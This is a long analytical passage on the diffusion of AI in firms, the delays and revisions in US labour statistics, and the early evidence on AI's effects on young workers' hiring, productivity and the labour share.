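Official surveys of firms give lower figures. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and just under 10% in August 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The American figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and a firm may answer no while its employees use chatbots on their own initiative. Still, these surveys measure whether the organisation itself has taken up AI, which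 the usage figures do not.

The growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. The adoption figures below come from only two readings each, so they are rough.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| METR's time horizon | Since 2023 | 4 months |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3 months |
| Performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | Estimate of September 2026 | 3 months |
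| US firms using AI | 2023 to 2025 | 17 months |
| EU firms using AI | 2024 to 2025 | 21 months |
| Share of US working hours with generative AI | November 2024 to August 2025 | 19 months |

At these rates, over 18 months the time horizon would grow about eighteenfold and the share of firms using AI would roughly double. The rows are not strictly comparable, because a share cannot exceed 100% and a time horizon has no such limit. The adoption surveys also predate the agents of 2026, which can do far more without supervision than the chatbots most people used in 2025.

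### Does diffusion have a speed limit?

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that the use of AI lags behind its capabilities. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt them, and their wider diffusion as people and institutions adapt. Invention can move quickly, but the later steps depend on how fast people learn new skills, organisations change their routines and lawmakers change the rules. Better model test scores don't speed up any of these changes.

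Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. An organisation can often discover such failures only by trying a system on a small scale, which takes time even when everyone wants the technology to succeed.

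Electricity is the historical model for their argument. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines by the order of the work instead of their distance from a shaft, but this required new buildings, layouts and jobs. Computers followed a similar path. Firms bought them in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

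Those who expect AI to spread faster reply that software agents may need much less reorganisation than electric motors, which did not deliver their full benefit until firms built new factories around them. An agent can use the computers, files and messaging systems that a firm already has, and a manager can brief it much as they would brief a freelancer. As agents improve, they can also do more of the integration work themselves, such as learning an old database or writing the software that connects two systems. The *Remote Labor Index* consists of projects that clients had already packaged for an outsider, and for work like this a firm could switch from a freelancer to an agent without much further reorganisation.

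The companies that build AI are an early test of how fast new capabilities come into use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and write code faster and run more experiments than before. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than its usage figures suggest. Conditions for adoption are also about as favourable there as anywhere, because the staff know the technology, the firm has every reason to adopt it, and most of the work is already on a computer.

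Even there, agents are much less reliable than benchmarks suggest. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam calculates that the extrapolated 80% time horizon of the best systems in September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about 9 minutes.

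Part of that gap comes from comparing the best system anywhere with the ones these companies were using. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to factors of 33 and 41. Some real tasks may also be impossible, as his critics have objected. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach an 80% success rate. But this objection explains less about why, as Naam finds, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

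In the OpenAI figures, which cover real work, agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours but reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, which are 10 to 20 times shorter. In METR's original tests, the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Kwa and colleagues also found that, on tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Much of a skilled employee's advantage comes from knowing the particular project, and an agent without that knowledge will sometimes fail at tasks a colleague finds easy.

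The 2026 data favour the faster view for self-contained work on a computer. Within about a year, agents went from failing nearly all freelance projects to passing two in five, and AI researchers changed their daily work in a similar time. For most other work, Narayanan and Kapoor's account still fits better. Agents remain unreliable where a task depends on judgment or local knowledge, so firms need people to check the results. Working out who checks what is the kind of slow organisational change Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The 2025 surveys showed firms' use of AI growing several times more slowly than its capabilities.

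AI now seems unlikely to take decades to come into use, as electricity did, for office work that firms already outsource, because cost, equipment and, increasingly, capability no longer hold it back. An insurer whose claims pass through old software, several departments and a regulator will take longer. But while capability grows faster than use, there are more and more tasks that AI could do for firms but doesn't yet do, and firms could hand over many of them at once when they find a dependable way to check an agent's work.

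## How long do official statistics take to show a change?

Suppose an insurer finds a reliable way to check an AI agent's work and stops hiring junior claims handlers at the start of July 2026. Nobody loses a job, but 100 people who would have started there over the next few months have to look for work elsewhere.

Four things delay the US government in seeing such a change in its own figures. Agencies need time to collect and publish data. Their first estimates are unreliable, so users wait for revisions or for more months of data. The categories they use may miss a change in the tasks that make up a job. And when the figures do change, someone has to work out whether the cause was AI or something else, such as interest rates or trade.

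### A hiring freeze in the data

The fastest official figures do not help in this insurer's case. The Labor Department publishes the number of claims for unemployment benefits every week, but Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that many jobseekers cannot claim, including those who have not worked recently. Larger employers must give notice of mass layoffs, but this requirement does not cover hiring freezes.

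The household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, does cover people who have never had a job. Interviewers ask about the week that includes the 12th of the month, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the results about three weeks after that week ends, so July's figures come out in early August. But the sample of 60,000 households is only about one in every 2,200 in the US, so it has less than a one in twenty chance of including any of the 100 people. If thousands of firms did the same, the survey would pick up some of the effect, though it would not count anyone who gave up looking for work as unemployed.

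If a change begins just after the survey week, the jobs data don't show it until the next month's survey. For its review *Federal Statistics* (2026), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 14 experts on the jobs data. One recalled that the business closures of March 2020 were not fully visible until the jobs report published in May.

The payroll survey appears in the same monthly report and covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The insurer's headcount would fall slowly as people left and nobody replaced them. But the survey sorts jobs by industry, not by occupation or age, so the figures would look the same if the insurer had lost senior managers.

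The job-openings survey should show the change sooner, because the insurer's vacancies disappear at once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reported the July figures on 1 September. This survey also leaves out occupation, and Beech calls its sample of roughly 16,000 workplaces relatively small.

The quarterly employment census is much more complete. It uses the tax records that employers file with their state for unemployment insurance, which cover about 97% of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on 28 August, used the count for March 2026, about five months earlier. The Census Bureau uses the same state records to build a dataset that follows individual workers from one employer to the next, with a lag of four to six months. Because that dataset includes workers' ages,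 it is probably the best official evidence of a freeze on junior hiring, but it does not include their occupations.

Only the annual occupation survey counts claims handlers in any detail, and it is very slow to register a sudden change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the May 2025 estimates pooled six half-yearly rounds of responses going back to November 2022. If the number of claims handlers nationwide fell by 30% in July 2026, only two of the six rounds in the May 2027 estimates would come after the fall. Assuming each round counted equally, those estimates would show a fall of 10%. The full 30% would not appear until the May 2029 estimates.

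Publication then adds about six months, according to Beech, but the Colorado Office of Labor Market Information's *Annual Occupational Employment and Wage Data Released for 2025* (2026) came out on 26 May 2026, a year after the date of the estimates. With a one-year delay, the full fall would become public in 2030.

| Source | Frequency | Time to first figures | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Monthly | 3 weeks | Mainly yearly updates to seasonal adjustment |
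| Payroll survey | Monthly | 3 weeks | Two monthly, then two annual |
| Job-openings survey | Monthly | 1 month | The following month, then annual |
| Quarterly employment census | Quarterly | About 5 months | In later quarters |
| Annual occupation survey | Yearly | 6 to 12 months | None as a rule, but pools three years of data |
| UK payroll tax records | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks | The following month |

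The last row shows that a nearly complete count can take less than five months. British employers report to the tax authority each time they pay their staff, and the statistics office turns those reports into a monthly count of employees. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) notes that the US has no equivalent. American employers file similar information, but only once a quarter and to 50 different states. Britain's own household survey drew so few responses that the UK stopped publishing its results for a time. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites this as a warning about survey data in general.

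### Revisions and shrinking samples

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that US employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023. According to GAO, it then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000, and finally 148,000 in February 2025, 18 months after the first report.

Late replies caused the first two changes. Manning and Mance, who both work at the bureau, write in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that staff generally have only 9 to 16 days to collect payroll data before they start work on the first estimate. In 2024, about 60% of responses had arrived by the first release and about 90% by the third. The other two changes came from the annual benchmark, in which the bureau replaces its survey estimate for March with the nearly complete count from tax records and adjusts the surrounding months to fit.

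Recent benchmark revisions have been unusually large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. A preliminary estimate in September 2025 had pointed to a cut of 0.6%, but by then the March figures were already five months old.

The next benchmark revision, a preliminary one for March 2026, is much smaller in total, at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. But in the information industry, which includes software and media, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 87,000 more jobs than the monthly figures had shown, or 3% of the industry's employment. Anyone who had read those monthly figures as a sign of AI cutting software jobs would have overstated the loss.

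Some of the error comes from firms that have just opened or closed. Manning and Mance write that adding a new firm to the payroll survey takes at least a year, and a firm that has closed is unlikely to reply. The bureau fills the gap with a model based on past openings and closures. The model works well in stable conditions but badly when the economy changes suddenly, as it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. If AI lets new firms start with fewer employees than before, the model would overstate job growth until the tax records arrived. The bureau adjusted the model in February 2026 to reduce the errors.

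Survey response rates also fell between October 2015 and September 2025, from 87% to 69% for the household survey and from 62% to 42% for the payroll survey. The studies GAO reviewed found that lower response rates caused little bias in the unemployment rate, but they did not examine estimates since 2021.

The loss of precision is better established. The bureau used to require its household survey to be precise enough that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3 points. That raises the change the survey must detect from about 340,000 people to about 510,000, in a labour force of about 170 million. The bureau has also stopped publishing payroll figures for some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing, partly because too few firms respond. This matters for detecting AI's effects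 on employment because the first ones may well be confined to a few narrow industries.

Twelve of GAO's 14 experts called the jobs report's overall accuracy acceptable for policy and business decisions. But one said that large revisions can delay decisions, and now averages three months of payroll figures before drawing conclusions, which is sensible but adds to the delay in observing a change.

The government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 did more sudden damage. September's jobs report came out on 20 November instead of 3 October. No households were interviewed for October, so the US has no unemployment rate for that month and no household estimates for the fourth quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. The bureau could collect payroll data later because firms keep records, but "the household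 survey cannot be conducted retrospectively," said Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump had fired as head of the bureau that summer after a disappointing jobs report. September's figures were the last full measurement of hiring and unemployment that the Federal Reserve would have for its December decision on interest rates, Fortune (2025) reported.

The survey was still disrupted in November, when its response rate fell to 64.0%, the lowest on record. Unemployment had to change by 0.26 percentage points from September to be statistically significant, compared with the usual 0.21 points for a one-month change. A missing month most affects researchers who study small groups, such as young people in one occupation, because they often have to combine several months of interviews to get a large enough sample.

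### Changes inside a job

Even a fast and accurate survey can miss what AI changes. In Liu's warehouse, for example, robots take over some of the work but everyone keeps their job. Employment statistics generally do not record how much autonomy workers have, how fast they must work, or how many hours they spend on each activity. AI may also weaken the local job market without causing any mass layoff to report.

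The payroll survey includes average hours and pay by industry, so a general fall in warehouse hours could show up within weeks. But that figure wouldn't show whether robots had taken over some of the work or customers had ordered less. The insurer's remaining junior staff may now spend the day checking claims that an AI agent has drafted. That change would be just as hard to detect, because their job titles and pay are the same.

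The US government's O*NET database describes the tasks people do in more than 900 occupations. Researchers use it to estimate which jobs AI could affect, but it is much less useful for tracking change. Beech notes that it averages only 71 observations per occupation, that updates are infrequent, and that some of the data go back to 2006. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data*, the government updates its official list of occupations only about once every ten years, most recently in 2018. Someone who supervises AI agents therefore has to be classified under a title that predates ChatGPT.

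Official statistics also cover freelancers poorly. AI agents have improved very quickly at self-contained freelance projects, but the payroll survey, the quarterly census and the occupation survey exclude independent contractors, who usually cannot claim unemployment benefits either. The household survey includes them but often misses informal and gig work. Tax returns record their income, but researchers may wait a year or more for the data. A designer or video editor who loses half their clients to AI could therefore still count as employed in the household survey and not appear in any other official figure until long afterwards.

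A bill before the U.S. Congress states that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks, skills and workflows, not on whole occupations. If that is right, published job figures are least informative early on, when officials would most like a warning.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

If complete data showed that insurers were hiring 20% fewer young claims handlers than two years earlier, AI would be one possible explanation. But a series of bad storms could have cut the insurers' profits, higher interest rates could have slowed hiring everywhere, or the firms could have moved claims work abroad. More accurate counts of claims handlers would not show which of these caused the drop.

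One way to settle it would be to compare insurers that adopted AI with similar insurers that did not, before and after adoption. The Census Bureau has much of the data needed. It publishes survey results every two weeks on whether firms use AI, and it holds records that follow workers between employers. But as Beech points out, it has not linked the two. Its more detailed annual survey of businesses has asked different questions about AI in different years, which makes it hard to follow a firm over time.

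Linked data would help, but some doubt would remain. A yes-or-no question about AI use groups a firm whose staff sometimes use a chatbot with one that has handed most of its insurance claims to AI agents. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research group, warns that poor definitions of AI can lead surveys to overstate or understate its use, and that some workers don't know they are using it. Early adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. If fast-growing insurers buy AI first, the jobs they add as they grow could hide the jobs AI replaces.

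The "China shock" shows how long it can take to identify the cause of a change. US imports from China rose through the 1990s, and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 14 million at the end of 2007. The payroll survey recorded the decline month by month, but it did not show how much was due to Chinese competition and how much to automation or the 2001 recession.

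The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson produced the best-known estimate of how Chinese imports affected US jobs in *The China Syndrome*, a 2012 working paper published in 2013. They compared local areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. If imports were to blame, a town that made furniture should have lost more jobs than one that made aircraft, because furniture makers faced far more competition from China. To rule out changes in American demand as the cause, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which depended on conditions in China. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The more exposed areas also had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability and other benefits.

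More than ten years therefore passed between China's entry into the World Trade Organization and this evidence. Publication lags explain little of that delay, since the job losses were public within weeks. National averages made the harm harder to see. IRIS (2025), a research institute at the University of Michigan, observes that automation and trade around the turn of the century raised general prosperity but did lasting damage to particular communities.

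Ten years is probably too pessimistic for AI. In the early 2000s, many economists expected workers to adjust to trade fairly smoothly, and few were looking for lasting local damage, whereas many are already looking for AI's effects. But customs officials recorded Chinese imports product by product, and nobody keeps a comparable record of which firms use AI for which work. Even a five-year delay would be long. If the share of US firms using AI kept growing as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would go from 10% to 100% in under five years. Growth would slow before then, but much of the adoption could be over before economists agreed on its effects.

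A government can avoid this part of the delay by helping displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss. It needs to establish whether AI was the cause only if it wants to reserve the help for those displaced by AI, or to tax or restrict the technology responsible.

### Proposals to repair the data

Most of the 2026 proposals concern categories and attribution. Beech's brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the first of three, mainly describes the gaps, with detailed recommendations to follow. One way to address these gaps, based on the brief's diagnosis, is to link firms' answers about AI to their workers' employment records. This would reduce the attribution delay because researchers could see what happened to hiring and pay in the firms that adopted AI.

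Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* recommends that Congress and the Labor Department provide stable funding and common standards to help states collect more detailed wage records. Employers send these records to their state each quarter, giving each worker's name and pay but typically not the job title, hours or place of work. Some states now ask for one or more of those details. If the records included job titles and hours, analysts could look for a fall in claims handlers in a nearly complete count, and could tell a cut in hours from a cut in hourly pay. Because the records follow people over time, they would also show where displaced workers went. They would still arrive months late, and they would not show when a worker's tasks changed but the job title stayed the same.

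The states' experience also suggests that this repair would be slow. Officials in ten states told researchers that some employers gave every employee the same job code, or listed everyone as working at headquarters. Correcting such errors costs money, and basic federal funding for the agencies that would correct them has fallen by more than 30% over two decades, after adjusting for inflation.

Other proposals would add questions about AI to existing or planned surveys. The Economic Innovation Group wants to expand federal surveys and combine them with administrative data. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants AI questions added to a new survey of young people before its first interviews in 2027. Both would help with attribution, and well-chosen questions could also detect changes in tasks. But the youth survey will follow the same people for decades, so it is better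 suited to understanding AI's effects than to detecting them early. A bipartisan bill in Congress, described in *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), would create a federal framework for collecting and publishing data on AI deployment. This would help with attribution if firms described their use of AI in enough detail.

The main remedy for falling response rates is to let households answer online. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau plan to introduce this option in 2027, which could make the unemployment rate more precise. Officials told GAO that limited funding may delay full implementation. At the end of October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* still described the online option as under development.

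None of these proposals would speed up publication much, but the monthly surveys already take only three or four weeks. Attributing changes to Chinese imports took years, so linking AI use to employment records looks like the best place to start. The Census Bureau already holds both sets of data, though it would also need to ask firms what work they use AI for.

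## What have the indicators of AI's effects shown so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the clearest sign of AI in employment data is weaker hiring of young people for jobs that AI could largely do. This appears in payroll records in the United States and in some records in Denmark and France. Total employment in these countries has not clearly changed because of AI. Economists disagree about how much of the weaker hiring AI caused, and some studies do not find weaker hiring at all.

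### The gap among young American workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at US firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees of firms that appear in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it there. This measure is based on GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each task in the job.

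Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, where November 2022 is 100). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, as at the insurer that stopped recruiting junior claims handlers, rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

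About half of the 19% gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of jobs lost. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by 4 percentage points over the next 11 months. That is slightly slower than its average pace since ChatGPT came out, whereas AI capabilities have grown exponentially.

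ADP's records arrive monthly, but the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, when the shortfall had already reached about 15%. The delay arose because someone had to look at the right age group in the right occupations and the shortfall had to grow large enough to stand out, not because the data were published slowly.

Other changes around 2022 could also explain the result. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result. To test the other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, with and without adjusting for each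 explanation. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Education matters most, but this is hard to interpret. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt graduate jobs even without AI. But AI is also best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The true figure could lie between the estimates with and without this adjustment, or outside them if there is some other cause.

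Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and their relative position among young workers rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and the reversal was complete by late 2022. A simple return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates were falling.

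Two further findings suggest that AI is contributing to the decline. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and does not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. It is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Some other difference between these occupations or states could still explain either finding.

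The size of the gap is in greater doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources give very similar figures for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, possibly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against assuming that effects are as large across the whole economy as in ADP's data, since young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found work at firms outside the sample.

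Relative measures can also make a decline sound worse than it is. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young and older workers in the US household survey. It finds a relative decline of about an eighth for young workers in exposed jobs, although the number of young people in those jobs has hardly changed.

### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Exposure ratings cannot show whether a firm uses AI. Danish researchers can find out because Statistics Denmark can link surveys about AI to monthly records of every employee's job and pay. Two studies have done this and reached different conclusions.

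In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that had not. By December 2024, the average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. This is strong evidence against AI adoption as the cause of the decline, though firms might also hold back on hiring because they expect to use AI later.

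The second study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), is by economists at Denmark's central bank. It estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 for firms that first reported using AI in 2023, then measured how far employment later departed from that trend. Compared with firms that did not use AI, the adopters employed 6% fewer people than their trends implied after two years and 11% fewer by late 2025. The shortfall was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others. Again, the firms hired less but did not lay off more people, and wages did not respond.

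Later data explain only part of the disagreement, since Bonin and colleagues already find a 6% shortfall at about the time Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. The two teams also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encourages chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues asked firms when they started using AI. Firm size may matter more. Bonin and colleagues' entire effect comes from adopters with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time staff. Large adopters showed no shortfall, so a study that gives large employers more weight could find no effect.

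The central bank result also has a weakness, because it relies on projecting firms' growth from only two years, 2021 and 2022, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. If the firms that bought AI were already growing unusually fast, some of them would have slowed down anyway. Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect, because a firm may choose AI and a smaller workforce as parts of the same plan.

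Their study also depended heavily on having the right data. When they repeated the exercise with the same firms' annual accounts, the possible effect ranged from about −8% to +5%, too wide to be informative. They could identify early adopters only because Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI in a year when the EU's common survey dropped the question. Such comparisons are getting harder as more firms adopt AI. Use among the surveyed firms rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), a podcast page from the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, gives 59% for Danish firms now. Bonin and colleagues argue that firms still not using AI are no longer a credible comparison group.

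The AI-adopting firms that are shrinking employ too few people to change national employment noticeably. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said that the expected transformation "has begun in Denmark", according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). But because total employment was stable, she inferred that people who might have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere.

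### Why the national trackers see so little

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, publishes the most-cited tracker of AI's effect on the US labour market. The lab measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, reasoning that mass automation would shrink the occupations most at risk. In autumn 2025 its researchers reported in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, that the labour market had been "characterized broadly by stability" in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The tracker's 2026 edition still shows no discernible disruption.

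The Yale result is consistent with the payroll study. A common index of change in the mix of jobs is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. In ADP's sample, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10% of workers, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in those occupations therefore removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. If nothing else changed, the index would move by about half a percentage point, which the usual turnover between occupations could easily hide.

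*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), published in July by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), examines the mix of occupations as well as employment in exposed jobs. It reports that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Some of the exposed occupations, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, had been declining for years, so DEWR fitted a model to 355 occupations from 2015 onwards to test whether growth had changed after ChatGPT's release. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 2% less employment by February 2026 than its earlier trend implied.

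That estimate stops being statistically significant with either of two alternative exposure ratings, or when DEWR leaves the pandemic out of the earlier trend. Employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than employment of older people, the opposite of the American pattern. Jobs in software development are up 25% since November 2022, according to a ministerial release from DEWR. The department treats its result as a reason to keep watching. More usefully than most trackers, it says what would make it more confident, namely finding the same relationship with the other exposure ratings in future updates.

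Results elsewhere in Europe are mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but finds no clear difference in total employment at firms that use AI intensively. Kauhanen and Rouvinen, in *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, repeated the American analysis using Finland's income register and found no displacement of young workers. In Norway, Facius and Iacono found effects too small to be statistically significant and said it was "simply too early to tell" (Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026)). Chatbots reached all these countries at about the same time, so either their firms have responded differently or some of the American gap is due to something specific to the United States.

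Some indicators appear to contradict each other only because they count different things. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses new claims for unemployment benefits and finds no statewide surge from occupations exposed to AI. Yet *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland analysis, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. It rose because people in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing jobs faster, and a longer search does not produce a new claim. Claims in California did rise among college-educated workers in exposed occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area, so there may also have been some layoffs.

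Studies of recent graduates also seem to disagree. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate misses that loss because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Averaging over all graduates also dilutes an effect that falls mainly on those with certain degrees.

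Together, these studies suggest that AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some exposed occupations. The American and Danish records show the same pattern under different methods, and the American gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The size of AI's contribution is much less certain, and nobody has yet shown that AI caused a loss large enough to change a national total.

### Productivity and the labour share

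If AI is transforming the economy, output per hour should eventually rise faster. In the third quarter of 2026, US nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the past two years' range and close to the average since the 1940s.

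Productivity growth of 2.1% could include a sizable contribution from AI or none. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of US working hours in August 2025. If that share kept doubling every 19 months, it would have risen by about 3 percentage points over the following year. If AI made each of those added hours 20% more productive, it would, by a rough calculation, have added about 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, more than a quarter of the total. That would matter a great deal if it lasted, but productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

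Firm-level evidence suggests a smaller effect. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The share of EU firms using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. If adopters are of average size, a 4% gain at 6.5% of firms adds less than 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth. Forecasts do not narrow the range much. Abildgren and Jensen, in *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi*, present scenarios for Denmark in which AI adds between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points to annual growth for a decade.

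The labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees, looks more dramatic. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a labour share below half since records began in 1929.

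The labour share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces. AI could cause this by replacing workers, or by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. But higher profit margins, weaker bargaining power for workers or a shift towards industries that employ few people could also cause it, and the share had been falling gradually for decades before ChatGPT.

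The fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, the only employment effect of AI with good evidence, is too small to explain much of this decline in the labour share. These workers make up less than 6% of ADP's sample and earn less than average, so they probably receive about 4% of all pay. If AI had reduced their employment by 19%, and none of the missing workers had found another job, total pay would be about 0.8% lower and the labour share 0.4 points lower. Since most people do find other work, the real effect would be much smaller. AI may have lowered the labour share more by raising profits than by reducing employment, but the labour share alone cannot show whether it has.

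### Two readings of the small effects

One reading of the indicators is that AI has had little effect so far. Most Danish firms now use AI, but the clearest effects are slower hiring at small firms and among people in their early twenties. Many of those people have found work elsewhere, as workers did after earlier changes in technology. Adjusting for education halves the American gap, and the pandemic distorts every comparison. On this reading, AI is a useful office tool that has slightly changed who hires whom, and governments have no large disruption to detect.

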